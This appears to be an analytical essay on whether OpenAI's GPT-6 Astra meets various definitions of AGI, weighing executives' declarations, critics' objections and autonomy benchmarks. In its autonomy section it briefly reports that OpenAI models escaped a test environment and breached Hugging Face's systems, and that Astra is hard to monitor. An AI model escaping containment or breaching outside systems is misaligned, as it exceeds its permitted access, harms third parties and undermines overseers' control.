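OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called AGI "not a super-useful term" in a television interview in summer 2025, Fortune (2025) reports. He later said on the Big Technology podcast that "we never defined that", according to Windows Central, although OpenAI's charter had defined it in 2018. He also told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI or come very close. A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and that AGI still needed a number of medium-sized breakthroughs. The Verge quoted the exchange in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

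Information Age reports that on 1 September 2026 the Sources podcast released an interview in which Altman called AGI very poorly defined and an irrelevant marketing term. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

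Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman answered that nothing in a contract depended on the term any more and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Frederic Lardinois reported the exchange for The New Stack, and *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes it.

Brockman gave some idea of what he counted as AGI. Forlini reports that he linked the new era to computer use, in which the model works through the screen as a person does. Before that, an agent could mostly use only software that someone had written a special connection for. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described a system that can learn from its user and adapt to their needs. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its parameters or by writing notes to itself, so he would not share Hendrycks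 and colleagues' objection to notes as a substitute for memory.

None of this requires a system to choose its own goals. Brockman told Stratechery that human judgement, oversight and control must last forever. A colleague told reporters that OpenAI had taken care to teach Astra to stay within what the user intended. In a separate statement, OpenAI describes deciding "what is worth doing" as a key long-term role for people. By Brockman's standard, AGI has broad competence and considerable autonomy, but people still choose the goals.

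Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, had already declared AGI once that year, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AI had achieved it (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). His standard then was whether AI could run a billion-dollar company. But he went on to describe AI systems that create an app, do well briefly and then fail (*Jensen Huang Says We've Achieved AGI*, 2026). He also cited the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

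Running a company would be a much more demanding test than creating an app that fails, because it takes autonomy and a lot of initiative. In a post on 6 September, Huang congratulated OpenAI, mentioned 400,000 more chips and announced that AGI had arrived, without giving a standard for judging whether it had. *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, an ANI wire story in The Tribune, reproduces the post. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

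### Doubts about competence, autonomy and goals

Most critics doubted that Astra was competent enough. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. This is a fair objection to a definition that covers every human ability, but it counts for less against the charter's definition, which covers only most paid work and may not include those things.

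Walsh and Johnson also objected to inferring AGI from benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3. Walsh doubts that any single test could measure general intelligence. Johnson thinks nobody can judge whether AGI has arrived without a stable definition. The AI researcher Gary Marcus similarly complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts that Huang never defined AGI but accuses critics of changing their criteria. It points out that Marcus helped to write a definition of AGI and then used ten requirements from a bet, some of which look more like superintelligence.

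Performance at paid work would be the most relevant evidence that a model meets the charter's definition. OpenAI has its own benchmark for this, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that it was missing from the launch. Without that result, the claim that GPT-6 Astra meets the central clause of the definition lacks support, though the omission doesn't show that the model performed badly.

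The doubts about autonomy concern longer jobs. Before Astra, Todd argued that AI was worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He rejected the reply that models were already intelligent enough and only needed better software around them, writing that AGI does not exist yet if nobody has built that software.

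His case also mentioned simple web navigation, and Astra has weakened that part of it. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra completed 72.6% of tasks, taking about 40 minutes on each, according to the ANI story. That is good evidence that it can work autonomously for less than an hour, but little evidence that it can do the several days of work that OpenAI's Level 3 describes. The evidence is stronger in computer security, where OpenAI judged that Astra could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

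Autonomy also depends on whether people are willing to leave a system unsupervised, which is riskier when the system is harder to monitor, as Astra is. Axios reports that in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. An agent that does this is acting without direction, but employers would not consider it good work.

Hardly any of the September critics objected that Astra lacks its own goals. Deutsch's argument implies this objection, but OpenAI is not trying to meet his standard. He considers the ability to reject other people's aims part of general intelligence, while the Senate bill treats an AI's rejection of those aims as a loss of control.

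### Whether AGI is a milestone

Another objection, which predates Astra, is that it hardly matters when a company reaches AGI, because the effects depend on whether companies build useful products, train their staff, reorganise their work and get permission from regulators. Those changes took decades with electricity. A system may be able to run a firm's accounts while the bank still refuses to let software approve payments and the auditor still wants a person's signature. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, has immediate effects, and an explosion settles whether engineers have succeeded in building one. No equivalent event would show that a system is AGI, so on this view people can only recognise it in retrospect, from what it changed.

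A related problem with the charter's definition is that automation changes the value of work. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at work worth $60 billion in an economy worth $100 billion. If automation cuts the price of that work by 90% and nothing else changes, the work is now worth $6 billion out of $46 billion, or 13%. The system no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work, even though it has not become less capable.

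The history of the Microsoft deal supports the argument. OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make AGI a contractual milestone, judged first by a board, then by a profit figure and then by a panel, and eventually removed it. Brockman also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment. The September declarations triggered no new legal review. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) explains that the American review was voluntary and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Investors also seem to have reacted little, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), though they may have expected the news.

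The argument is weaker for AI research. A developer that builds a system able to do such research can use it the same day, without waiting for other industries to adapt. Todd thinks this could greatly speed up progress. He also worries that calling today's systems AGI makes people expect too little from later ones. He suggests naming the ability that matters, such as automating AI research, and avoiding the term "AGI" where possible. Each of those abilities could still have large effects at a recognisable time, even if AGI as a whole does not.

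### One model, several verdicts

Applying the definitions to Astra as it stood in September 2026 gives roughly these results:

| Standard | Result for Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generally smarter than humans | Arguable | Excellent test scores, but no agreement on which humans or which tasks |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Little published evidence across whole occupations |
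| The same, and highly autonomous | Not shown, and harder to meet | Good results on tasks of under an hour, not on jobs lasting days |
| Able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Not shown | A matter of markets as well as ability |
| Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Almost certainly passes | OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips |
| Chooses its own goals | Fails | OpenAI trained it to keep to what users intend |

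Both loose and strict readings of AGI serve someone's interests. A loose reading helps OpenAI sell subscriptions and Nvidia sell chips, and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* makes this point about Huang's post. Under the old contract, a loose reading would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, while a strict one would have benefited Microsoft. When the system belongs to another developer, the charter gives OpenAI a reason to prefer a strict reading, which postpones the point at which it must stop competing and help. Critics have interests too, such as a bet to win or a reputation for scepticism. These motives are a reason to ask each speaker for a definition and evidence, but they do not show who is right.

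The autonomy clause affects a small firm's costs. In the earlier example, the owner pays $50 for the system and spends $600 worth of her own time. If the system needed only one hour of her attention, as the bookkeeper does, the close would cost $150. She therefore could not estimate her largest cost, her own time, from an advertisement that promises AGI but leaves out "highly autonomous".
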